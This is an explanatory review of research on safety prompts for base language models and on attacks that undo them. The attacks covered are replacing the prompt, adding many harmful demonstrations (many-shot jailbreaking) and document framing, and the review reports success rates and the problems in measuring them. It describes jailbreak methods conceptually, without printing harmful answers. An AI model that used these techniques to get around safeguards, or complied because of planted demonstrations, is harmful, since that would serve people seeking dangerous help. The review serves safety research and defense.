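# Overriding In-Context Safety Demonstrations with Harmful Examples and Document Framing

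## How a prompt alone makes a base model behave like a safe assistant

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a very large collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. To produce new text, software runs the model, picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. A base model has had this training but no later training to follow instructions or to refuse. Given a question, it continues the text in a way that its training documents make likely, which may not be an answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures: the model repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background, or answers in a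 form that users do not like.

Developers of commercial assistants train the model further by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers, on human judgments of which answers are better, or on both. The result is a safety-trained model. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it follows ordinary instructions and refuses requests that violate its developer's safety policies.

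A base model can also act as a safe assistant without further training. Someone writes a short preamble and a few sample exchanges in which a careful assistant answers questions, adds the user's question, and lets the model continue the text. The preamble and examples together form a safety prompt. Because only text produces the safe behavior, other text may be able to remove it, such as harmful examples, sometimes in large numbers, or wording that makes the prompt look like a kind of document in which harmful text is normal. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on safety-trained models, and the results do not necessarily hold for base models.

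### Learning from examples in the prompt

A safety prompt works through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. The prompt places k pairs of a query xᵢ and a response yᵢ, called demonstrations or shots, before a new query x. The model receives the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x and produces a response to x that fits the pattern. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes this input as the demonstrations and the new question joined into one string. A base model has nothing but this string to work from, so the "assistant" is a pattern in the string.

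A safe demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and a harmful demonstration pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer. Wei and colleagues use the term in-context attack (ICA) for putting harmful demonstrations before a harmful request, and in-context defense (ICD) for putting safe demonstrations before the user's request. An ICA with dozens to hundreds of demonstrations is called many-shot jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The demonstrations need not share a topic with the final request. They share a general level of safety, which Wei and colleagues argue the model picks up along with the format.

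### Two early safety prompts

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early prompt of this kind, written at the AI company Anthropic. The prompt is about 4,600 words long and consists of fourteen invented conversations between a human and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the paper's authors wrote it ad hoc, before they had any tests to optimize it for. The assistant does not refuse a harmful request in any of the conversations.

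The prompt nevertheless made the models safer. Askell and colleagues compared base models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without it. With the prompt, the models did better on questions about harmlessness and generated less toxic text, and for toxic inputs the reduction grew with model size. According to Askell and colleagues, this is because larger models are better at recognizing the kind of character that the conversations imply, and then write as that character. But the harmlessness test had only about fifty items, which the researchers wrote themselves, and it measured which of two ready-made responses the model favored. A model can pass such a test and still write a harmful answer when a user keeps asking for one.

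Lin and colleagues built a much shorter prompt two years later and called it URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". The default version has 1,011 tokens. Its parts, in order, are:

- **A description of the document.** A line under a heading presents what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and specifies which headings mark queries and which mark answers.
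- **Rules of conduct.** The assistant is helpful, respectful and honest, writes well-structured answers in an engaging tone, produces nothing harmful, unethical or illegal, and may turn down controversial topics. Lin and colleagues adapted these rules from the instructions that accompany Llama-2-chat, Meta's safety-trained model of 2023.
- **A refusal.** A user wants to hurt a friend who stole money. The assistant expresses sympathy, declines, and recommends talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.
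- **A borderline request with a lawful answer.** A detective wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the assistant lists legal interview techniques.
- **A harmless request.** A user asks about types of renewable energy and gets a numbered list.

The user's query comes next, under the same heading as the earlier queries, and the base model fills in the answer. One example in three is a refusal. Lin and colleagues also tried versions with one example and with eight.

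| Prompt | Examples | Refusals among them | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 14 conversations | 0 | about 4,600 words |
| URIAL, one example | 1 (renewable energy) | 0 | 543 tokens |
| URIAL, default | 3 | 1 | 1,011 tokens |
| URIAL, eight examples | 8 | 1, plus a further example on safety | 2,026 tokens |

The one-example version of the prompt keeps the rules but contains no refusal, and the base model Llama-2-70B still averaged 4.88 out of 5 on a safety rating with it. Together with the results of Askell and colleagues, this suggests that a description of the right sort of assistant can be enough to make a capable base model refuse, even when the prompt shows no refusals. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, going from three examples to eight improved the safety rating, so the examples may matter more for weaker models.

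The contribution of the rules is less clear. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the base model Mistral-7B with every subset of the three URIAL examples, both with and without the rules. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores on a ten-point scale, the rules made no notable difference, whereas each added example raised the first-turn score. The examples also had to be coherent, since moving each answer to the wrong question lowered the first-turn score from 6.99 to 5.04, below the 6.52 that the model reached with no examples. MT-Bench measures helpfulness and barely tests refusals, so the rules may matter more when a request is harmful.

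Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompted behavior fades when a conversation moves away from what the examples cover. In the second turn, Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 4.65, against 7.42 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The researchers suspected that the lack of two-turn examples was the cause, and rewriting the examples with two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Later work has kept the basic design. For instance, *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) restyles and combines the examples to balance factual accuracy against safety.

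Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its safety-trained version to explain why a thousand-token prompt can partly replace training. They had the safety-trained model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked the chosen token at every position. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings and connecting words, or words used to apologize and refuse. They clustered near the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the knowledge and that training mainly selects a manner of speaking, which a prompt can also select.

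The comparison gives the base model the beginning of the safety-trained model's answer at every step, so once a refusal has started, the base model's predictions match the rest of it. But the few tokens on which the two models differ include those that determine whether the model refuses at all, so a small share of tokens can determine the whole response.

### Safety in the context and safety in the weights

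A safety prompt changes only the model's context, which is the text it receives. Without the prompt, the base model behaves as it did before. A safety-trained model's tendency to refuse is also in its weights, so it will refuse many harmful requests even when the context contains only the request. An attacker who can change only the text has to overcome that tendency because they can't remove it.

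Askell and colleagues showed that the behavior a prompt produces can be trained into a model's weights, which leaves no safety prompt to remove. Their method, context distillation, trains a new model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model makes with it. If C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ the new one, training minimizes the divergence D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)), a measure of how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, though not all. Human raters preferred the prompted model in about 53% of comparisons.

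The line between the two kinds of model is not completely sharp, because pretraining documents can themselves contain refusals and discussions of safety. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe requests and fixed the first few tokens of its responses. With one opening, 0.2% of the responses were harmful, compared with 42.4% for a variant that differed only in punctuation and spacing. With the same weights, the model could thus either refuse or comply, depending on a trivial difference in context. Developers can also shift this balance on purpose. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to pretraining reduced the share of successful attacks on base models from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% with a further variant. The claim that a base model is safe only in its context is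 therefore an approximation, and it fits best where pretraining included little material about refusal or safety.

### Three ways to undo a safety prompt

An attacker can replace the prompt, outnumber its examples or reframe the text.

Replacement is the simplest method. The attacker drops the safety prompt and writes a different one, for example with harmful demonstrations instead of safe ones, so there is no safe context left to overcome. Outnumbering keeps the safety prompt and adds harmful demonstrations until compliance is the prevailing pattern in the context. Reframing, or document framing, also keeps the safe examples, but makes the whole prompt look like a kind of text whose natural continuation is harmful, so that the model no longer treats it as a transcript of a careful assistant.

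Which of the three methods are available depends on who controls the prompt. Anyone running an open-weights model controls the entire prompt, the first tokens of the response, and the generation settings. That person can use all three methods, though replacement makes the other two largely unnecessary. A safety prompt doesn't protect against someone who can leave it out. It can only help someone who wants a safe assistant and has to handle other people's input.

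When an operator runs a base model as a service, the operator's software puts the safety prompt before the user's text, the same order that Wei and colleagues prescribe for in-context defense. The user cannot delete, edit or replace the safety prompt, but can still outnumber its demonstrations with harmful examples or add text that changes how the document is framed.

Such a user has two advantages. The user's text is closer to where the answer begins, and it can be longer than the operator's examples. The three examples in the default URIAL prompt take up about a thousand tokens, while many services accept far more than that from a user. An operator can limit the length of the input, but another weakness of base models is harder to fix. The headings that separate queries from answers in a prompt like URIAL are ordinary text, so unless the operator filters the input, the model can't reliably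 tell the operator's examples from a user's imitation of them.

When Wang, Chen and colleagues gave base models harmful demonstrations, they used these in place of the URIAL prompt, which they tested separately for comparison. Their study therefore measures the effect of replacing a safety prompt. It does not directly show how many harmful demonstrations a user would need to overcome a safety prompt that is still in the context.

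### Counting successful attacks

Nearly all the evidence is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answered, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. For n requests with one response each, ASR = (1/n) Σ J(qᵢ, yᵢ), where J is 1 if the judge classifies response yᵢ to request qᵢ as a success and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts.

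Two sets of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench (2023) has about 500 short requests, but many are near-duplicates, so some researchers use a reduced set of 50. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to provide broader coverage and make results comparable, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. It includes standard requests, contextual requests that embed the harmful aim in a realistic setting, requests about copyrighted text, and requests with images. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), it also includes a classifier that its developers trained to approximate human judgments.

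The judge that takes the least compute checks each response for refusal phrases. One recent version, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), counts a response as a success if it has at least ten characters, is not an error message and contains none of 30 phrases. Such a judge wrongly counts refusals in unusual words as successes and harmful answers that begin with an apology as refusals.

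Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases is especially misleading for base models. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that these models rarely refuse but often fail to give a useful answer. If a base model responds to a harmful request with three more questions, it has not refused, so the phrase list will count the attack as successful. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 rate each response for relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail.

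An experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the problem. It tested eight attacks on three chat models with 50 AdvBench requests. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. In a sample of 50 responses from Vicuna-7B, one of the three models, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

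The same study included an in-context attack with twenty harmful demonstrations. On Vicuna-7B, its attack success rate was 40% by phrase matching, 4% by a trained classifier and 44% by the model judge. The rate by the model judge was 24% with no attack, so the demonstrations account for only 20 of the 44 points.

Model judges also need checking. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it would overstate the attack success rate on these data by about a sixth. Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, so they would mostly understate it. Adding one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful text reversed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.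 This especially matters for prompted base models, because the examples in their prompts teach them to add apologies and disclaimers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how judge errors affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes, then the expected ASR is TPR·α + FPR·(1−α). Two models with the same true rate can therefore get different scores if the judge's TPR or FPR differs between them. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparisons between base models and safety-trained models run this risk because the two fail in different ways, and a judge may handle one kind of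 failure better than the other.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. Many studies count a request as answered if any of several responses succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times, unchanged and at an ordinary randomness setting. Even without an attack, the ASR was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the model judge.

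## Harmful examples given to base models

The most direct evidence on base models comes from a 2024 study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, who replaced the safety prompt with three harmful demonstrations. Base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then complied with most harmful requests. Their answers were also more detailed than those of safety-trained models that the researchers had fine-tuned to be harmful.

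### How the study worked

The researchers collected 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy violations and economic harm. They tested five base models. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the others were the 7-billion-parameter versions of two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and InternLM. Each base model received the questions in four ways:

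- with no examples, only headings that marked the query and the answer
- after URIAL, the safety prompt in which one of three examples is a refusal
- after three plain examples, which paired further questions from the researchers' own collection with answers by text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model
- after three harmful demonstrations

For a fifth comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained version of each model on a small set of harmful examples, a method called Shadow Alignment. These models received the questions without any examples.

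GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on five aspects. Relevance measures how fully the response obeys the harmful request, from 1 for refusing or going off topic to 5 for directly doing what the user wants. The other four are clarity (structure and concision), factuality (accuracy), depth (supporting evidence) and detail (technical content). Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to lower a score because a response was illegal or unethical. They revised the instructions until people approved of 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations, which is a weaker check than comparing its scores with independent human scores.

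### Why the average hides the safety effect

These are the scores for the largest model, Llama-2-70B:

| Condition | Relevance | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Plain examples | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Harmful demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
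| Malicious fine-tuning (safety-trained model) | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

Wang and colleagues treat the average score as the level of risk. By that measure, URIAL makes the model slightly more dangerous than no examples (3.29 against 3.13), and the same is true of the other four base models. This is an artifact of the scoring. A good refusal is short, well organized and true, and it usually gives reasons, so it scores well on clarity, factuality and depth. A model that refused every request could average 3.4, with 1 each for relevance and detail and 5 each for the other three.

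Relevance is the better guide to whether a safety prompt works, and it averaged 1.22 under URIAL and 4.22 with harmful demonstrations, on a scale of 1 to 5. The study gives no attack success rate, but the mean relevance scores limit what it could be. At most 5.5% of the responses under URIAL can have scored a 5. With harmful demonstrations, at most 19.5% can have scored a 1, the score for a refusal or an irrelevant answer. Both limits depend on GPT-4's judgment, but only very large scoring errors could explain the gap.

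### How much the harmful examples add

Replacing a safety prompt with harmful demonstrations both removes the safe context and adds a harmful one. The relevance scores without examples help separate the effects of these two changes.

| Base model | URIAL | No examples | Harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.52 | 3.93 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.32 | 3.70 | 4.25 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.22 | 3.55 | 4.22 |
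| Baichuan2-7B | 2.57 | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| InternLM-7B | 3.02 | 3.25 | 4.30 |

On the Llama models, roughly three quarters of the rise in relevance comes from removing URIAL. The harmful demonstrations add the rest, along with much of the improvement in depth and detail. On Baichuan2 and InternLM, most of the rise comes from the demonstrations, because URIAL did little to stop these models from obeying. URIAL protected the larger Llama models much better than the smallest one. A safety prompt thus seems to need a capable base model to be effective, whereas harmful demonstrations worked about equally well on all five models.

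Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, support the first of these findings with a different test. They removed parts of URIAL from the three Llama 2 base models, asked 100 safety-related questions, and had GPT-4o rate the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-2-70B scored 5.00 with the full prompt, 4.43 with the rules and headings but no examples, and 1.74 with only the headings. Llama-2-7B scored 4.97, 3.19 and 1.47. Removing the rules and examples therefore eliminated most of the safety without any harmful examples. The examples mattered more than the rules, especially for the 7B model, which still scored 4.75 with the examples and headings but no rules.

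Without headings, rules or examples, the 70B model scored 2.16, slightly safer than with headings alone, probably because a base model without headings often fails to answer anything. Huang and colleagues rated its helpfulness at 1.89 without headings and 3.11 with them. Anything that helps a base model answer questions can also help it answer harmful ones.

This may also explain an odd result in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the plain examples produced higher relevance than the harmful demonstrations on every base model (4.72 against 4.22 on Llama-2-70B, for instance). If the plain examples were harmless, a base model needs only to see the question-and-answer pattern to obey, and harmful content mainly improves the quality of the answer. But Wang and colleagues took these examples from their own collection of questions and do not specify whether they were harmful, so the comparison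 can't settle whether a harmful demonstration produces more obedience than a harmless one.

Two further experiments used Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. In the first, the researchers varied the number of examples, and the risk scores leveled off at three examples. In the second, they kept the number fixed and increased the share that were harmful, and the scores rose. The content of the examples therefore has some effect beyond teaching the format. Because the scores measure risk as the researchers define it, part of the rise may again reflect better answers rather than fewer refusals.

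How the harmful demonstrations were written made little difference to obedience. When the researchers tried other versions on Llama-2-7B, relevance stayed between 4.40 and 4.49, and the changes mostly affected depth, clarity and factuality. The demonstrations also worked on requests unlike the three examples. Llama-2-7B averaged above 3.9 in all eight categories, and both smaller Llama models averaged above 3 in English, Chinese, German and French.

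### Refusals without a safety prompt

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contrary to Wang and colleagues' assumption that they rarely do. The paper tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns but no preamble or examples. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

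The researchers counted refusals by their opening phrases, which is an imperfect measure. They warn that small changes to a prompt can shift a base model's behavior considerably. They call some of LLaMA 1's refusals incompetent, meaning that the model claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. Still, the result matters for any experiment that starts from a base model with no safety prompt, because the success rate before the attack may be far from 100%.

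The training data may account for some of these refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include its refusals. But LLaMA 1's pretraining text almost entirely predates ChatGPT, and that model also refused about half of the requests. A comment on the post reports a test of Pythia-12B, a base model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only speaker labels, and 100% after a short description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent too. Like the early safety prompts, the description led to refusals without including an example of one.

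The prompt labels could therefore explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who marked the text as a query and an answer and did not mention an assistant. The models also differed. Llama-2-7B's mean relevance without examples was 3.93, so at most 27% of its responses could have been refusals or irrelevant answers, well below the refusal rate for LLaMA 1.

### Comparison with malicious fine-tuning

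Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful examples takes more computing power and skill than writing a prompt. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that putting harmful demonstrations in a base model's prompt gave higher average scores than fine-tuning for all five models, by between 0.26 points on Baichuan2 and 1.03 on InternLM. Relevance was also higher for all five.

The two methods started from different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a prompt is generally stronger than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had already learned to refuse, and 15 passes over a small dataset may have left some of that training intact. On Llama 2, relevance after fine-tuning fell from 3.92 at 7B to 3.14 at 70B, which could mean that refusals remained stronger in the larger models or that the training recipe suited small models better. The base models had no refusal training to undo, and only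 they received examples with each question.

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weights model doesn't have to overcome refusal training if they can prompt the base model instead. When a developer publishes both the base model and the safety-trained version, refusal training gives no protection if the base model can follow three harmful examples.

### Attacks that leave the safety prompt in place

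Wang and colleagues replaced URIAL instead of adding to it, which is the main limit of their evidence for an operator whose safety prompt stays in place. Two studies from 2022 come closer to the operator's situation, although neither used harmful demonstrations as a deliberate attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. Such deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behavior are known as red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which of four kinds of model they had been given:

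- a plain base model, with one example conversation to make it act as a dialogue partner
- a prompted model, based on the fourteen conversations from Askell and colleagues
- the prompted model with a filter, which generated 16 responses and kept the two that a separately trained scoring model rated least harmful
- a safety-trained model, which the researchers had trained to maximize the scores of the same kind of scoring model

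After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and the prompted models. The scoring model's harmfulness scores also differed little, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model scored as slightly less harmful. This contradicts the earlier tests by Askell and colleagues, in which the same prompt reduced toxic output. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs in those tests were less adversarial than people who adapt to each reply. A safety prompt that passes a fixed test may therefore offer little protection against someone trying to defeat it in conversation.

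The filter helped much more than the prompt. Filtered models were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers. Larger safety-trained models were harder to attack according to the scoring model, which they had been trained to score well on, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from the prompt's failure. The prompt's fourteen conversations contain no refusal of a harmful request, so the result may not hold for URIAL, which includes one. The researchers also used context distillation on the prompted models, so not all of these were strictly base models. The workers saw two responses at each turn and chose the more harmful, which gave them two chances per turn to get a harmful response. Raters also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample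 of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The other study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), looked at what happens as a conversation goes on. It tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind, with a handwritten prompt that made it act as a chatbot. A second copy of Gopher played the user. Across half a million generated opening questions, a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive.

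The researchers then used each of four methods to generate 4,000 longer dialogues, with up to eight turns per speaker. In the three methods where the simulated user tried to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue continued. An offensive reply also became more likely as the number of consecutive offensive replies before it rose from one to seven.

In-context learning offers a simple explanation. The chatbot's replies become part of the text it continues, so each offensive reply acts as a harmful demonstration. The safety prompt is still at the top of the context, but the examples nearest to the next reply are offensive. If so, an attacker would not need to write a long list of harmful exchanges, because getting one offensive reply could make the next easier to get.

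The dialogues do not prove this, however, because a provocative user or an offensive topic could cause several bad replies in a row even if the earlier replies had no influence on the later ones. Separating the two explanations would require holding the user's messages fixed and changing only the chatbot's earlier replies. The classifier also measured offensive language, which is a different failure from giving useful help with a harmful request. Perez and colleagues conclude that an operator should stop an offensive dialogue as early as possible, which holds under either explanation.

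### Newer base models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison by Wang and colleagues on newer base models. The nearest test is in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), which compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the number of harmful examples grew. Recent work on harmful demonstrations mostly leaves out base models. For example, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four safety-trained models and two intermediate training checkpoints of one of them, all of which had already learned to follow instructions.

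Researchers still test base models for safety, but with other methods. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts, since base models only continue text, and measured how often base models with 1.7 billion parameters completed them harmfully. The attack success rate was 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after pretraining on data that included refusals, moral lessons and harmful material rewritten with explanations of its risks. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests base models with the same set of requests. Neither evaluation puts harmful demonstrations before the request, so it remains open whether safety from pretraining survives a few examples of compliance.

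*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares models from a newer family on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process. Given identical prompts, the base model Qwen3-4B-Base followed the injected instructions 65% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version followed them 28% of the time. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish injections from ordinary requests using either model's internal activity, so the base model already represented the difference, and further training changed how the model responded to it. This suggests that newer base models are also easier to manipulate than their trained versions, but following a planted instruction is not the same as imitating a series of harmful answers.

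Newer base models could be more or less vulnerable than Llama 2. They are generally better at following examples, so they should also follow harmful ones better. But their pretraining data may contain more refusals and more conversations with careful assistants, as commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues point out for Qwen and Gemma. This could make a safety prompt harder to override. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

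## How the effect grows with the number of harmful examples

The base models in the study by Wang and colleagues needed only three harmful demonstrations, but safety-trained models need more. Some start to comply after five or ten, others only after dozens. In most tests, the success rate kept rising as researchers added more demonstrations. Nearly all the measurements below come from safety-trained models, so they mainly show how many examples it takes to overcome refusal training.

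### Up to twenty examples

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested the in-context attack on four safety-trained models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7B Qwen chat model, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They randomly picked 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, collected harmful answers to them, and placed between 1 and 20 of these request-answer pairs before each test request. They did this three times and averaged the results. The table gives attack success rates in percent by number of demonstrations.

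| Model | Test requests | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvBench | 1 | 8 | 45 | 87 | 89 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Qwen-7B | AdvBench | 0 | 1 | 43 | 50 | 55 | – |
| GPT-4 | AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 | 79 | 81 |
| Vicuna-7B | HarmBench | 19 | 24 | 59 | 60 | 62 | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HarmBench | 3 | 19 | 38 | 50 | – | – |
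| Qwen-7B | HarmBench | 9 | 10 | 43 | 46 | 53 | – |
| GPT-4 | HarmBench | 11 | 11 | 12 | 32 | 55 | 65 |

A dash means the examples did not fit in the model's context window. The three smaller models could process only 4,096 tokens, which left room for 15 demonstrations, or 10 on Llama-2 because its standard system message is very long.

GPT-4 answered 1% of the AdvBench requests with five demonstrations, 46% with ten, and 81% with twenty. A researcher who stopped at five would have concluded that the attack failed. Vicuna needed fewer demonstrations, and its rate rose from 8% with one to 87% with ten.

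Most of the increases are smaller on HarmBench than on AdvBench, and the models also answered more HarmBench requests without any attack. Part of the difference may come from the demonstrations, which used AdvBench requests. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so a test request from it could easily have a close match among the demonstrations. This was less likely for HarmBench requests, so the HarmBench figures are a better guide to how the attack works on unfamiliar requests. GPT-4 answered 11% of HarmBench requests with no attack and 65% with twenty demonstrations.

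On AdvBench, Wei and colleagues scored responses with both phrase matching and HarmBench's classifier, and a person decided when the two disagreed. Even so, their rates are hard to apply to other experiments. They report 89% for Vicuna-7B with fifteen demonstrations, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured 40% with twenty, using phrase matching. The two studies tested different selections of AdvBench requests and probably used different demonstrations.

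These results are dated, since all four models are from 2023. At the time, the attack compared well with methods that take far more computation. With as many demonstrations as would fit, it averaged 59.8% on HarmBench across five open-weights chat models. The best of six other attacks, which needs access to the model's weights and a long search, averaged 58.8%.

### Up to 256 examples

In 2023, many open models could fit only a dozen or so examples in their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024.

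In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested up to 256 demonstrations. They generated most of the harmful answers with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the demonstrations, formatted them as an earlier dialogue between a user and the assistant, and added the final request at the end. In its basic form, the attack requires access to the model through a programming interface, because ordinary chat products do not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

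The main experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's safety-trained model of 2023, and harmful requests in four categories. Claude 2.0 also served as the judge, with about twelve labeled examples in its prompt, and it matched human labels on 98% of 2,000 test responses. These are the shares of harmful responses in percent, with a simple average of the four categories in the last column:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Average |
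|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 46.1 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 59.2 |

Eight examples had almost no effect, and 205 produced harmful responses to more than half of the requests. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to that number, although the rate for the discrimination category rose only three points with the last increase in examples. In most of their runs, the final request came from the same category as the demonstrations, which favors the attack.

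The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per demonstration. A 4,000-token window holds about twelve demonstrations of that length, and Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to only about 2% of requests even with sixteen. Its weakness would have been almost undetectable in the short context windows of early 2023. A million-token window would hold nearly 3,000 such demonstrations.

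Anil and colleagues conclude that the safety training of the time was good enough against the short version of the attack and failed only in long contexts. This fits Claude 2.0 but not the version of GPT-4 that Wei and colleagues tested, which answered 81% of AdvBench requests after twenty examples. Two leading models from the same year could evidently differ greatly in how many examples they withstood.

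Some behaviors took fewer examples than others. When users asked Claude 2.0 harmless questions, about 8 demonstrations of insulting replies made it insult them more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. The researchers also asked five models yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. With more than 128 demonstrations, all five gave the undesirable answer almost every time. Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 and a later version of GPT-4 were safety-trained. The paper does not specify whether the other two, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, were the base or safety-trained versions, so their results don't establish how a base model responds to many harmful examples.

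A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, 200 HarmBench requests, and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best attack in HarmBench's own evaluation of that model, which confirms that it was unusually strong. The 31% rate was still well below the 46% average in the main experiment with the same number of demonstrations, so the choice of requests and judge again made a considerable difference.

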